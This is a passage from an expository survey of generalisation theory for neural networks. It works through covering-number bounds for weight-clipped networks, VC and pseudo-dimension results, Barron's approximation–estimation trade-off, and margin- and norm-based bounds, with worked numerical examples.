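The proof relies on every layer being Lipschitz. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani give an example of how covering can fail without this condition. The functions wx, with w and x both between 0 and 1, are easy to cover, but composing them with the single function 1/y gives a class with no finite cover at any distance. The weights 0.001 and 0.002 give almost the same product at x = ½, but the reciprocals of those products are 2,000 and 1,000.

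A clipped layer can magnify differences between inputs only by a limited factor. Suppose two inputs to a layer differ by at most t in every coordinate. Each unit's weighted sum then changes by at most t times the unit's row sum, and its bias cancels out. An activation such as ReLU does not enlarge the change. Each later layer multiplies the change by at most its own largest row sum, so the product of the layers' largest row sums bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

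If every weight lies between −B and B, a unit with n incoming connections has a row sum of at most nB. For the network with 661 parameters, the Lipschitz bound is 10B × 20B × 20B = 4,000B³. Some networks in the class reach this bound. For example, if B = 1, every weight is 1 and every bias is 0, raising ten positive inputs by 0.01 each raises the output by 40.

### How far a change in the weights can spread

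The next step compares two networks of the same architecture whose parameters all lie in [−B, B] and differ by at most η. The claim is that their outputs, on any input with coordinates between −1 and 1, differ by at most a fixed multiple of η. The proof goes through the network one layer at a time and keeps track of two numbers for each layer ℓ:

- s(ℓ), a limit on the size of any output of that layer;
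- e(ℓ), a limit on the difference between the two networks' outputs there.

Let D be the largest number of units in any layer, inputs included. At the input, s(0) = 1 and e(0) = 0. A unit adds up at most D signals of size s(ℓ − 1), each with a weight of at most B, and a bias of at most B. This gives

s(ℓ) ≤ B(D·s(ℓ − 1) + 1).

The weighted sum of a unit differs between the two networks for two reasons. The signals coming in differ by up to e(ℓ − 1) each, which contributes at most BD·e(ℓ − 1). The unit's own weights and bias also differ by up to η, and the weights act on signals of size up to s(ℓ − 1). Together,

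e(ℓ) ≤ BD·e(ℓ − 1) + η(D·s(ℓ − 1) + 1).

For the network with 661 parameters and B = 1, using the actual widths, the signals are at most 11 after the first hidden layer and 221 after the second. If each weight changes by at most η, the signals change by at most 11η after the first hidden layer, 20 × 11η + 221η = 441η after the second, and 20 × 441η + 4,421η = 13,241η at the output. Changing every weight by a millionth therefore changes the output by at most about 0.013.

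The general formula follows by induction. If B is at least 1, the first inequality gives s(ℓ) ≤ (B(D + 1))^ℓ, and the second then gives

e(ℓ) ≤ η · ℓ(D + 1) · (B(D + 1))^(ℓ−1).

The formula holds for ℓ = 1, where e(1) ≤ η(D + 1). If it holds for layer ℓ, then in layer ℓ + 1 the first term of the inequality for e is at most ℓη(D + 1)(B(D + 1))^ℓ and the second is at most η(D + 1)(B(D + 1))^ℓ, so their sum is at most (ℓ + 1)η(D + 1)(B(D + 1))^ℓ, as the formula requires. At the output, where ℓ = L + 1, η is multiplied by (L + 1)(D + 1)(B(D + 1))^L, which grows like the L-th power of the product of the weight range and the width.

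Petersen and Zech obtain the constant P(2BD)^L by changing the weights one at a time, since each of the P changes moves the output by at most (2BD)^L·η. For the same network, their constant is about 1.06 million instead of 13,241. This weakens the guarantee only slightly, because only the logarithm of the constant enters it.

### A grid of networks

The parameters of a clipped network form a point in the box [−B, B]^P, where P is the number of parameters. The interval [−B, B] can be divided into ⌈B/η⌉ pieces of length at most 2η, where the brackets mean rounding up. Every number in the interval is then within η of the midpoint of one of these pieces. Using these midpoints as the possible values of each parameter gives a grid of at most ⌈B/η⌉^P networks.

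Write K for the constant just found, so that moving the parameters by η moves the output by at most Kη. With η = ε/K, every clipped network is within ε of a grid network on every allowed input. The covering number therefore satisfies

ln N(ε) ≤ P · ln⌈BK/ε⌉.

With ε = 0.001 and B = 1, the network with 661 parameters needs about 13 million values for each parameter. Each weight can then be stored in 24 bits, whereas computers commonly use 32. The grid has about 10^4,708 networks, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 10,840, or about 16 per parameter. At the same ε and with a million points, the logarithm of the size of the Anthony and Bartlett cover is about 35 per parameter.

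### From the grid to every clipped network

The grid does not depend on the data, so the bound for finite classes applies to it. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes by no more than the prediction does. With a million examples, the gap of every network on the grid is below √((10,840 + 3.7)/2,000,000) ≈ 0.074, with 95% confidence. (A grid network's output may stray slightly outside the range on which the loss is defined. Cutting it off at the ends of the range fixes this without moving it further from its neighbours.)

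The loss changes by no more than the prediction does, so extending the bound from the grid to the whole class adds the usual 2ε for a cover, which is 0.002 here. Every clipped network therefore has a gap of at most 0.076.

Petersen and Zech's final theorem covers networks with inputs between 0 and 1, outputs and labels between −1 and 1, and B ≥ 1. The activation must not magnify differences and must map zero to zero. (If it magnifies differences by a bounded factor, that factor multiplies B.) The loss has Lipschitz constant C as a function of the prediction and the label together. They choose ε = 1/√m, which shrinks as the sample grows. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

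gap ≤ 4C · √( (P ln⌈P√m⌉ + L·P ln⌈2BD⌉ + ln(2/δ)) / m ) + 2C/√m.

The proof gives a factor of 2 in front of the square root, not the printed 4. The first term should also be P ln⌈PB√m⌉, because the number of grid values per weight is proportional to B, and the theorem leaves out this factor. The omission makes no difference at B = 1. The table applies the printed and corrected bounds to the 661-parameter network, for a million examples, C = 1 and 95% confidence.

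| Weight range B | Bound on the Lipschitz constant in the input | Square root as printed | Square root with the missing B | Bound on the gap as printed | Bound on the gap with both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 4 million | 0.130 | 0.135 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 4 billion | 0.141 | 0.151 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

These numbers are larger than 0.076 mainly because the theorem allows a loss range of up to 2.8 instead of 1. Relative to 2.8, a gap of 0.47 is a usable but weak guarantee. Reducing the printed bound to 0.1 would require 24 million examples, or about 36,000 per parameter.

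### Why the range matters so little

Raising B from 1 to 100 multiplies the largest possible slope of the network by a million, but the corrected bound by about 1.3. The range affects the guarantee only through the number of grid values per weight, and the guarantee depends on the logarithm of that number. Each tenfold increase in B adds 2.3 × (L + 1) to the logarithm, or 6.9 for this network. In Petersen and Zech's version, the logarithm is about 21 at B = 1.

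The number of parameters multiplies the whole logarithm. Widening both hidden layers from 20 to 40 units increases the number of parameters from 661 to 2,121, and at B = 1 the square root rises from 0.117 to 0.222. With 661 parameters, the weight range B would have to be about 68 million to give the same increase.

Statisticians use this to allow large weights. *Analysis of the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network* (Langer, 2018) lets the weight range of sigmoid networks grow as a fixed power of the number of examples, and the fitted networks still learn certain structured functions at the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same class of fully connected networks, with every weight and bias at most B. These networks need larger weights for greater accuracy,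 but B grows only as a power of the inverse error, so a uniform guarantee remains possible. In such results, the width has to balance estimation error against approximation error, while B can be large.

Because of the same logarithm, clipping improves the guarantee only slightly. Lowering B from 100 to 1 improves the bound on the gap by about a fifth and shrinks the class considerably. The theorem does not cover B below 1, but the grid count does. With B = 0.1 and the actual widths, the induction gives K = 137, so each weight needs about 13,700 values and the logarithm is 9.5 per parameter instead of 16.4. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound on the gap falls from 0.076 to 0.058. The largest possible slope falls from 4,000 to 4.

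The networks people train have so many parameters that the bound is uninformative. A network for 28 × 28 images with three hidden layers of 250 units and one output has 322,001 parameters. With B = 1 and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the printed theorem bounds the gap by 59, although the loss can vary by at most 2.8. It would take about 28 million images for the bound to drop below 2.8 and rule anything out.

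The bound is even further from being useful for larger networks. Petersen and Zech compare well-known image classifiers trained on the 1.2 million images of the ImageNet competition. All of them have more parameters than training images, the largest about a thousand times more. If P is at least m = 1.2 million, the printed bound is above 18 for every architecture, however small the permitted weight range. Such networks may still generalise well, since the theorem gives only an upper limit. A useful guarantee for them has to avoid the parameter count, which is the aim of later bounds.

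### What unbounded weights would change

Without a bounded weight range, the grid would be infinite and the proof would fail at its third step. The activation function determines whether another kind of uniform guarantee still holds.

The VC dimension of a ReLU network is bounded even with no limit on the weights. Petersen and Zech cite an upper bound of a constant times PL ln P + PL², where P is the number of parameters and L is the depth. For the network with 661 parameters, the formula gives about 11,000 before multiplying by the constant, which is unspecified.

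Clipping does not change which classifiers a ReLU network can represent when the sign of its output decides between yes and no. If we multiply all the weights by a small positive number a, the biases of the first layer by a, those of the second by a², and so on, the output is multiplied by a^(L+1) and its sign stays the same everywhere. If a is small enough, all the parameters fit into [−B, B], however small B is. Any lower bound on the number of examples that follows from the VC dimension therefore applies to clipped ReLU classifiers too. According to Petersen and Zech, if the VC dimension is k, then for every learning method and every number of examples m there is a distribution on which the method's error exceeds the best in the class by more than √(k/(320m)) with probability at least 1/64.

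This does not contradict the guarantee for clipped networks, because that guarantee requires a Lipschitz loss. The number of wrong answers is not a Lipschitz loss, since it jumps when an output crosses zero. After the rescaling, a clipped network may have all the right signs but outputs so close to zero that a Lipschitz loss is nearly the same as it would be if the signs were wrong.

For sigmoid networks, the known bounds without a weight range are much weaker. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani restate Anthony and Bartlett's bound on the pseudo-dimension, which grows roughly as the square of the product of the number of parameters and the number of units. For 661 parameters and 41 units, the bound is 746 million. The covering bound that follows from it applies only with more than 746 million examples. Clipping gives a guarantee with a million examples, provided one subtracts ½ from the sigmoid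 so that it maps zero to zero.

Noise can replace a weight limit. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani add Gaussian noise to the output of each layer and average the network's output over it. The noise blurs differences in a signal that are much smaller than its spread, so the next layer cannot magnify them, however large its weights. Their cover does not depend on the weights, and works for bounded, increasing, Lipschitz activations. In tests on MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 left accuracy almost unchanged. The bound depends on the noise level only through a logarithm, so even a standard deviation of 10^−240 gave a tighter bound than the others they compared. A computer would lose noise that small when rounding a signal of ordinary size, so the improvement at that level comes from the method of proof and not from any change in how the network behaves.

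With some activations, no distribution-free guarantee is possible unless the weights are bounded. One example is the one-parameter classifier that answers yes when sin(wx) ≥ 0, because w can encode any labelling of any number of suitably chosen points. Suppose the points ½, ¼ and ⅛ should be labelled yes, no and yes. Setting w = 5π gives sines of 1, −0.71 and 0.92, as required. In general, if point j is 1/2^j, any labelling is produced by w = π(1 + Σ 2^j), where the sum is over the points labelled no. The largest weight needed roughly doubles with each extra point. For 100 points it can reach 8 × 10^30, while a weight range of 100 is enough for only four.

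A sine wave is an unusual activation, but an ordinary-looking one can hide the same behaviour. Consider

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) + 0.01 · z³ · e^(−z²) · sin z.

This function is smooth and increasing, tends to 0 and 1 at the two ends, and differs from the standard sigmoid by less than 0.004. If two hidden units have weights w and −w, adding their outputs and subtracting 1 cancels the sigmoid parts, leaving 0.02 · (wx)³ · e^(−(wx)²) · sin(wx), which has the same sign as sin(wx) when w and x are positive. The network therefore has infinite VC dimension with only two hidden units. This construction fails if w is at most 1 and x lies between 0 and 1, because sin(wx) then never changes sign.

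The table shows what these results give for the network with 661 parameters. The quantities are of different kinds, but each takes the place of ln N in a guarantee, up to logarithmic factors.

| Activation | Weights | Measure of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | any range | VC dimension below 9,000 (Baum and Haussler) |
| ReLU | unbounded | VC dimension at most a constant times 11,000 (Petersen and Zech) |
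| Sigmoid | unbounded | pseudo-dimension at most 746 million (Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani) |
| Sigmoid with the added ripple | unbounded | VC dimension infinite |
| ReLU, or any other that maps zero to zero and does not magnify differences | between −1 and 1 | ln N(0.001) at most 10,840 |

All the failures depend on weights with unlimited precision, which no computer has. A weight stored in 32 bits can take at most 2^32 values, so a program with 661 such weights can compute at most 2^(32 × 661) functions. The same count limits how many Lipschitz functions a network of given memory can represent. The bound for finite classes then applies, whatever the activation and without clipping. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a million examples, it limits the gap to 0.086, compared with 0.076 when the weights are clipped to [−1, 1].

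## 1994: Barron's balance between approximation and estimation error

Uniform guarantees limit the estimation error, and universal approximation theorems concern the approximation error. In the early 1990s, statisticians analysed the two errors together. White (1990), in *Connectionist nonparametric regression*, proved that the total error of a fitted network tends to zero if the number of units grows suitably with the number of examples. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, showed how fast the error falls and how many units to use.

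### Networks that grow with the data

Hornik and colleagues had already pointed to schemes in which the number of units grows slowly with the number of examples. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat describe the principle as removing the approximation error slowly as data accumulate.

Statisticians call such a growing sequence of classes a sieve. *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives a modern version of White's scheme for one hidden layer of sigmoid units. Its limits on the number of units, the total size of the outer weights, and the total size of each unit's inner weights and bias all rise with the number of examples m. As in Kůrková's result, these limits ensure that a best network exists at every stage.

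If the limit on the outer weights stays fixed, the gap between training error and true error shrinks to zero across the whole class as long as P ln P grows more slowly than m, where P is the number of parameters. But the networks can then approximate only targets with a certain smoothness. Approximating every continuous function requires raising that limit along with P.

The fitted function converges to the target, but its weights need not converge. Suppose the target is a single sigmoid unit with outer weight 3, and the network has two hidden units. If both units have the target's inner weight and bias, any two outer weights that add up to 3 give the same function.

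White's result does not specify how many examples are enough. Determining that number requires an assumption about the target function, and Barron assumes a limit on how strongly it oscillates.

### Counting the waves in a function

Barron writes the target as a sum, or an integral, of waves. A wave such as 2 cos(3x₁ − x₂) has an amplitude, here 2, and a frequency ω for each input, here 3 and −1. Its contribution to the Fourier quantity C_f is the amplitude times the sum of the absolute frequencies, so 2 × 4 = 8. Adding sin(5x₂) brings C_f to 13. In general,

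C_f = ∫ (|ω₁| + … + |ω_d|) · |f̃(ω)| dω,

where d is the number of inputs and |f̃(ω)| is the amplitude at frequency ω. For inputs between −1 and 1, the target's Lipschitz constant is at most C_f if distance means the largest change in any coordinate.

In Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, the main theorem is that n sigmoid units can approximate such a target with a mean squared error of order C_f²/n, for any distribution of the inputs. The proof has three steps:

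1. Each wave depends on a single number, ω·x, and a fine staircase can follow it. On the cube, ω·x ranges over an interval of length at most 2(|ω₁| + … + |ω_d|), so the heights of the stairs add up to at most twice the wave's contribution to C_f.
2. A unit that jumps from −1 to 1 makes a stair twice as high as its outer weight. All the staircases together therefore form an enormous network whose outer weights have a total size of at most C_f.
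3. Draw n units at random from this network, with probabilities proportional to the size of their outer weights, and give each an outer weight of C_f/n with the original sign. On average the sample reproduces the target, up to a constant that the output bias supplies. As in an opinion poll, its mean squared deviation is at most C_f²/n, and at least one draw does no worse than the average.

The bound does not depend on the number of units in the enormous network, for the same reason that a poll's accuracy does not depend on the size of the population. The dimension d affects the bound only through C_f.

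The advantage comes from choosing the units to suit the target. Barron proves that if one fixes n functions in advance, such as polynomials or waves, and adjusts only their coefficients, the squared error for the worst target with a given C_f falls no faster than n^(−2/d). In ten dimensions, reducing the error tenfold would take 100,000 times as many functions, compared with ten times as many sigmoid units. This is because the number of unrelated waves of the same frequency grows exponentially with dimension, so any short fixed list misses most of them.

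### Why the weight limit grows

Barron's proof, like Cybenko's, uses sigmoids with large inner weights to approximate step functions. For example, at a distance of 0.1 above the threshold, where a step function would output 1, a logistic unit with one input outputs 0.62 if its inner weight is 5 and 0.993 if its inner weight is 50.

In Barron's proof, a fixed limit keeps the sigmoids too gentle to match the steps closely, which leaves an error that extra units cannot remove. Barron therefore lets the limit τ on each unit's inner weights (the sum of their absolute values) and on its bias grow with the number of units n, fast enough for this error to shrink along with the sampling error. For a ramp, which rises in a straight line from −1 to 1 and is flat on both sides, τ = 2√n is enough. The logistic sigmoid needs τ of order √n · ln n.

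The outer weights instead have a fixed limit: their absolute values must sum to at most C, where C is at least C_f. This is much stricter than clipping. With 850 units and C = 10, the average absolute value of an outer weight is at most 0.012, while clipping each one to [−10, 10] would allow the absolute values to sum to 8,500.

All the parameters now lie in a bounded region, so a finite grid of settings covers the class, as in the covering argument for clipped networks. Barron spaces the grid for each kind of parameter separately and shows that, for ramp units,

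ln N(ε) ≤ (n(d + 2) + 1) · ln(8eC(1 + τ)/ε).

With 850 units, ten inputs, C = 10 and τ = 58, the class has 10,201 parameters, and ln N(0.1) is at most 120,000, or about 12 per parameter. Like the weight range of a clipped network, τ appears only inside the logarithm, so increasing it adds little to the bound. However, these networks can have a Lipschitz constant of up to Cτ = 580, while the target's is at most 10.

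### The best number of units

Barron considers the network with the lowest squared training error on the grid. The target is the average value of y for a given x, and y lies in a known interval. (The network's output is cut off at the ends of that interval.) The expected squared distance between this network and the target is then of order

C_f²/n + (nd/m) ln m.

The first part is the approximation error. The second is the estimation error, roughly the logarithm of the size of the cover divided by the number of examples. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives C_f²/n² = (d ln m)/m, so the best number of units is

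n = C_f · √(m/(d ln m)).

At this n the two errors are equal, and their sum is 2C_f · √((d ln m)/m). For C_f = 10, ten inputs and a million examples, the best n is about 850. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Units n | Approximation error | Estimation error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 850 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
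| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.38 | 1.39 |

With 100 million examples, the best number of units rises to about 7,400 and the sum falls to 0.027. The limit τ for ramp units rises from 58 to 172. The permitted weight range therefore grows roughly as the fourth root of the sample size m.

How useful a bound of 0.24 is depends on the target. The bell-shaped function exp(−π(x₁² + … + x_d²)/4) has C_f = d, so in ten dimensions it matches the example. Its values lie between 0 and 1, and for inputs spread evenly over the cube they are almost always close to 0. Always guessing 0 gives a mean squared error of only 0.014. Barron's bound reaches that level at about 400 million examples, or more once the omitted constants are included. If y lies in an interval of length 1, one choice of constants that Barron's theorem permits multiplies the estimation error by 3 and then the whole sum by 2.5. With 850 units and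 a million examples, the bound is then at least 1.2, although the squared error cannot exceed 1.

In practice nobody knows C_f in advance. Barron therefore fits networks with many values of n and C, and adds to each training error a penalty proportional to the number of bits needed to specify the network. The network with the lowest total satisfies a bound of the same order as if C_f had been known.

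Petersen and Zech describe the same trade-off more generally for deep networks, using their uniform guarantee for the estimation error. That guarantee shrinks more slowly, as the square root of (P ln m)/m. Replacing (nd/m) ln m with it in Barron's example makes the best number of units about 660 and raises the sum of the two errors from 0.24 to 0.45. Halving the error then takes about eight times as many examples instead of four. Barron's estimation error has no square root because he uses the squared loss. When a network is close to the target, the difference between their losses varies little from one example to the next, so the worse of the two rarely looks better by chance.

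### Where the dimension returns

If we know only that a target's first derivatives are bounded in the mean-square sense, no method can guarantee an error that falls faster than m^(−2/(2+d)). In ten dimensions, halving the error takes 64 times as many examples. The exponent in Barron's bound does not depend on d, because a limit on C_f excludes most of these targets.

This limit is demanding in high dimension. C_f is guaranteed to be finite if all partial derivatives up to an order just above 1 + d/2 are square-integrable, which means up to order seven for ten inputs. For targets this smooth, classical methods learn at least as fast as Barron's bound, but the number of coefficients they need grows exponentially with d. Some functions with far fewer derivatives also have a finite C_f.

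Even when C_f is finite, it can grow exponentially with d. Barron gives products of one-variable functions as an example. If g(t) = cos(πt) − ⅓ cos(3πt), which stays between −1 and 1, then the product g(x₁)⋯g(x_d) has C_f = 2πd · (4/3)^(d−1), which is 837 for ten inputs and about 30,000 for twenty. With ten inputs, matching the sum of 0.24 would take about six million units and 12 billion examples. Barron suggests that networks with more layers may do better on some of these functions.

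Ma and Yang (2026), in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, found the best possible rate for Barron's class. Apart from logarithmic factors, the squared error falls as m^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)). With ten inputs, halving the error therefore takes about 3.6 times as many examples, so Barron's bound, which requires four times as many, was already close to optimal. Deep ReLU networks attain the optimal rate with weights below a constant that does not grow with the sample. Learning these functions therefore does not require the growing weight limit in Barron's method, which uses a single hidden layer. Ma and Yang's networks have a depth of order (ln m)², and most of their possible connections are absent.

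### Finding the network with the lowest training error

White's and Barron's results apply to a network that minimises the training error, or the training error plus a penalty. Geman and colleagues call White's assumptions about this minimisation "optimistic". Gradient descent can stop at a network that is worse than the best one in the class, and the bound does not limit how much worse.

Barron made some progress on this problem in 1993. Building on work by Lee Jones, he showed that one can add the units one at a time, keeping the earlier units' inner weights and biases fixed, and still reach an approximation error of order 1/n. Each search then involves only a few more parameters than there are inputs. But the function being minimised can still have many local minima, and Barron knew of no algorithm that provably finds accurate networks in time polynomial in d.

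Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, allow for imperfect training and reach a different conclusion about width. They study yes-or-no classification by networks with one hidden layer of W units and every parameter between −1 and 1. They assume that some network with W₀ units classifies all possible data correctly, with an output at least c away from zero. Any network with W > W₀ units that minimises the usual cross-entropy loss on m examples then has, with high probability, an error rate of order at most

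W₀/(cW) + d(W₀ + c)√(ln 4d)/(c√m),

plus a small term for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. This version is for activations that, like ReLU, do not magnify differences.

Extra width does no harm here, whereas it increases the estimation error in Barron's bound. This is because the parameters are bounded and the loss is cross-entropy. A 1,000-unit network can hold 100 copies of a 10-unit network, which together output 100 times as much as the original. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as correct outputs grow, so the minimiser must have large outputs of the correct sign at most training points. The wider class can also fit noise with outputs 100 times as large, which cancels the gain from larger correct outputs.

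Imperfect training matters less for wide networks. If the training loss is within a factor q of its minimum, only the first term of the bound grows, by a factor of q, and making the network q times as wide offsets this increase.

The number of examples needed is still large. With ten inputs, W₀ = 10 and c = 1, the second term falls to 0.1 at about 4.5 million examples, ignoring constants. Yu and colleagues also prove that for some distributions, networks of any width that minimise the loss on fewer than about W₀ examples generalise poorly. Their theorem requires a positive distance between the two classes of inputs, which rules out noisy labels. When the classes are separated in this way, the universal approximation theorem ensures that a suitable W₀ exists, but W₀, like C_f, may be impractically large.

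## 1996–2026: Bounds that measure the weights instead of counting them

A guarantee based on the number of parameters is empty for a network with more parameters than training examples, yet such networks often predict new cases well. Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, proved a guarantee that depends on A, the largest sum of absolute incoming weights at any unit, and not on the number of parameters or units. A similar sum appears as V in Anthony and Bartlett's cover for sigmoid networks, but there it is inside a logarithm that is multiplied by the number of parameters.

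### Margins and the fat-shattering dimension

Bartlett's networks output a real number, positive for yes and negative for no. Training usually pushes the output towards 1 or −1, not just to the correct side of zero. An example whose output is on the wrong side of zero, or within 0.5 of it, has a squared error of at least 0.25, so if the average squared error on the training examples is 0.01, at most 4% of them can have such an output.

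The margin of an example is the output if the correct answer is yes, and minus the output if it is no. A large margin is therefore a confident correct answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

true error rate ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + √( (2/m) · (F ln(50em/F) log₂(1250m) + ln(4/δ)) ).

Here γ is a threshold chosen in advance, and F is the fat-shattering dimension of the class at scale γ/16. The fat-shattering dimension is defined like the pseudo-dimension, except that the function producing each pattern must lie above or below the chosen height at every point by at least the given scale.

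The functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with Lipschitz constant 1 have infinite pseudo-dimension, because they can pass just above or just below zero, in any pattern, at any number of points. At scale 0.1, they must pass at least 0.1 above or below zero at each point. Going from below at one point to above at the next then requires a change of at least 0.2, so the points must be at least 0.2 apart and only six fit.

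With a million examples and 95% confidence, the square root in Bartlett's bound is 0.10 if F = 10 and 0.85 if F = 1,000.

The margin also prevents the bound from being lowered just by shrinking the weights. Shrinking all the weights of a ReLU classifier does not change its predictions, which is why clipping does not reduce its VC dimension. But shrinking the weights also shrinks the margins, so more training examples fall below γ and the bound rises.

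### Why the number of units drops out

To bound F for sigmoid networks, Bartlett uses the sampling argument that Barron used to prove his approximation theorem and attributed to Maurey. Bartlett applies it to a single unit whose inputs lie between −1 and 1 and whose weights have absolute values that sum to A. If s inputs are drawn at random in the way Barron draws units, their average, multiplied by A, approximates the unit's weighted sum with a mean squared error of at most A²/s. With A = 5, 2,500 draws give a typical error of at most 0.1, however many inputs the unit has.

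The same argument produces a cover. If a list of N functions covers the possible signals, every unit in the next layer is close to one of at most N^s averages of functions from the list. The logarithm of the new list's length is s ln N, so each layer multiplies the entropy by s, and the width does not matter. However, the layers nearer the input need more draws:

1. For accuracy ε at the output, the output unit needs s of order A²/ε².
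2. The output unit can magnify errors in its signals by a factor of A, so the layer below has to be accurate to about ε/A. This takes s of order A⁴/ε².
3. The next layer down needs A⁶/ε², and so on to the inputs, where the list contains only the d input coordinates and their negatives.

For l layers of units, the powers of A add up to 2 + 4 + … + 2l = l(l + 1). The gap grows as the square root of the entropy. For a fixed margin and bounded inputs, the second term of the guarantee is therefore of order

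(cA)^(l(l+1)/2) · √((ln d)/m),

apart from logarithmic factors, where c is an unspecified constant. Bartlett published the journal version in 1998 as *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*.

A network with a million units thus has the same guarantee as one with a hundred, as long as the total weight entering each unit is equally small. Bartlett offered this as a possible reason why networks with more weights than training examples can generalise. The result also supports two common practices that keep weights small, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and early stopping.

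### What clipping gives

Clipping limits each weight's absolute value to B, but the sum of these values can reach kB for a unit with k inputs, so Bartlett's bound grows with the width for clipped networks.

The network with 661 parameters has three layers of units and at most 20 inputs to each unit. With B = 1, A can be 20, which makes the factor A⁶ 64 million. Even if c were 1, the second term would fall to 1 only at about 10^16 examples, while the theorem that counts parameters gives a bound of 0.1 at 24 million examples. Widening the hidden layers to 40 units doubles A and so multiplies Bartlett's factor A⁶ by 64, while the parameter-count bound less than doubles.

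Clipping keeps A at 1 only if the weight range shrinks as the network widens, to 0.05 for 20 inputs and 0.001 for 1,000. This is much more restrictive than limiting A directly. A unit with 1,000 inputs and A = 1 may put all its weight on one input, but if its weights are clipped at 0.001, it can reach a total of 1 only by weighting every input equally.

### Random labels

Bartlett's proof requires bounded activations, so it does not cover ReLU networks, which had become standard in image recognition by the 2010s. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether any limit on such networks as a class could explain their success. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and then trained them again with every label randomised. The table shows accuracy without weight decay or other explicit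 regularisation, where guessing would give 10%.

| Network | Parameters | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

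Random labels required no change to the training settings and lengthened training only by a small factor. An Inception network trained on ImageNet with random labels from 1,000 categories reached 95.2% training accuracy.

These results imply that no useful distribution-free guarantee can cover every network of such an architecture, because it would also have to hold for data with random labels, where the networks in the table have a gap of 0.9. Zhang and colleagues make this point using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in a class can match coin-flip labels on the training inputs. A value near 1 makes the resulting guarantee uninformative, and they conclude that the networks in their experiments come close to that value.

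A restriction on the weights helps only if it excludes the networks that memorise. Zhang and colleagues found that, with weight decay, the Inception and fully connected networks still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, whereas AlexNet did not converge. So the usual amount of weight decay sometimes prevents memorisation, but not reliably.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label experiment counts against the idea that gradient descent only ever reaches a small and simple part of the class. If that part were simple, the training error on random labels should have been high, but the same training procedure fitted them almost perfectly.

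### Spectral norms in deep networks

A bound can still distinguish the two cases if its value depends on the weights that training finds. The usual method applies a uniform guarantee to each of a series of nested classes, with weights of size up to 1, 2, 4 and so on, and gives each class a share of the failure probability δ. Each network then gets the bound for the smallest class that contains it.

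Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, measure size mainly by the spectral norm ‖W‖ of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For a ReLU network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_l, they define the spectral complexity

R = (‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_l‖) · ( Σ (‖Wᵢ − Mᵢ‖₂,₁ / ‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The norm ‖·‖₂,₁ adds up the Euclidean lengths of the incoming weight vectors of all the units in a layer. Mᵢ is a reference matrix that one fixes before seeing the data, such as zero or the initial weights. With high probability, the error rate of every network is at most the share of training examples with margin below γ, plus a term of order

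R · (typical length of an input) / (γ√m),

apart from logarithmic factors. The proof covers one layer at a time and adds up the errors, as for clipped networks, but uses Maurey's lemma to cover each whole matrix without counting its entries.

The product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance. The generalisation bound here is proportional to that product, whereas for clipped networks the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant appeared only inside a logarithm.

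Bartlett and colleagues trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random ones. The gap between test and training error was about 0.3 with true labels and 0.9 with random labels, and the product of the spectral norms rose and fell with the gap. During training the product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but the margins grew as well, and dividing the product by the margins removed the growth. By the same measure, MNIST digits were easier than CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100, which sorts the same kind of photographs into 100 categories, was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Spectral complexity therefore ranks these tasks sensibly, which a parameter count cannot do because the network is the same size for all of them.

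Clipping controls the spectral norm only loosely. For 100 × 100 matrices with B = 0.1, the spectral norm is 10 if every entry is 0.1, but typically about 2 if the entries are 0.1 with random signs. The identity matrix has spectral norm 1 and passes every signal on unchanged, but clipping reduces its diagonal entries to 0.1.

### Depth, width and the choice of norm

Earlier norm bounds for ReLU networks contained a factor of 2 for every layer. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, avoided multiplying these factors by carrying out the layer-by-layer argument inside a logarithm, where they add instead. They measure each weight matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For ten layers, their bound replaces a factor of 1,024 with 4.7, but it still contains the product of the matrix norms, which is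 itself 1,024 if every Frobenius norm is 2.

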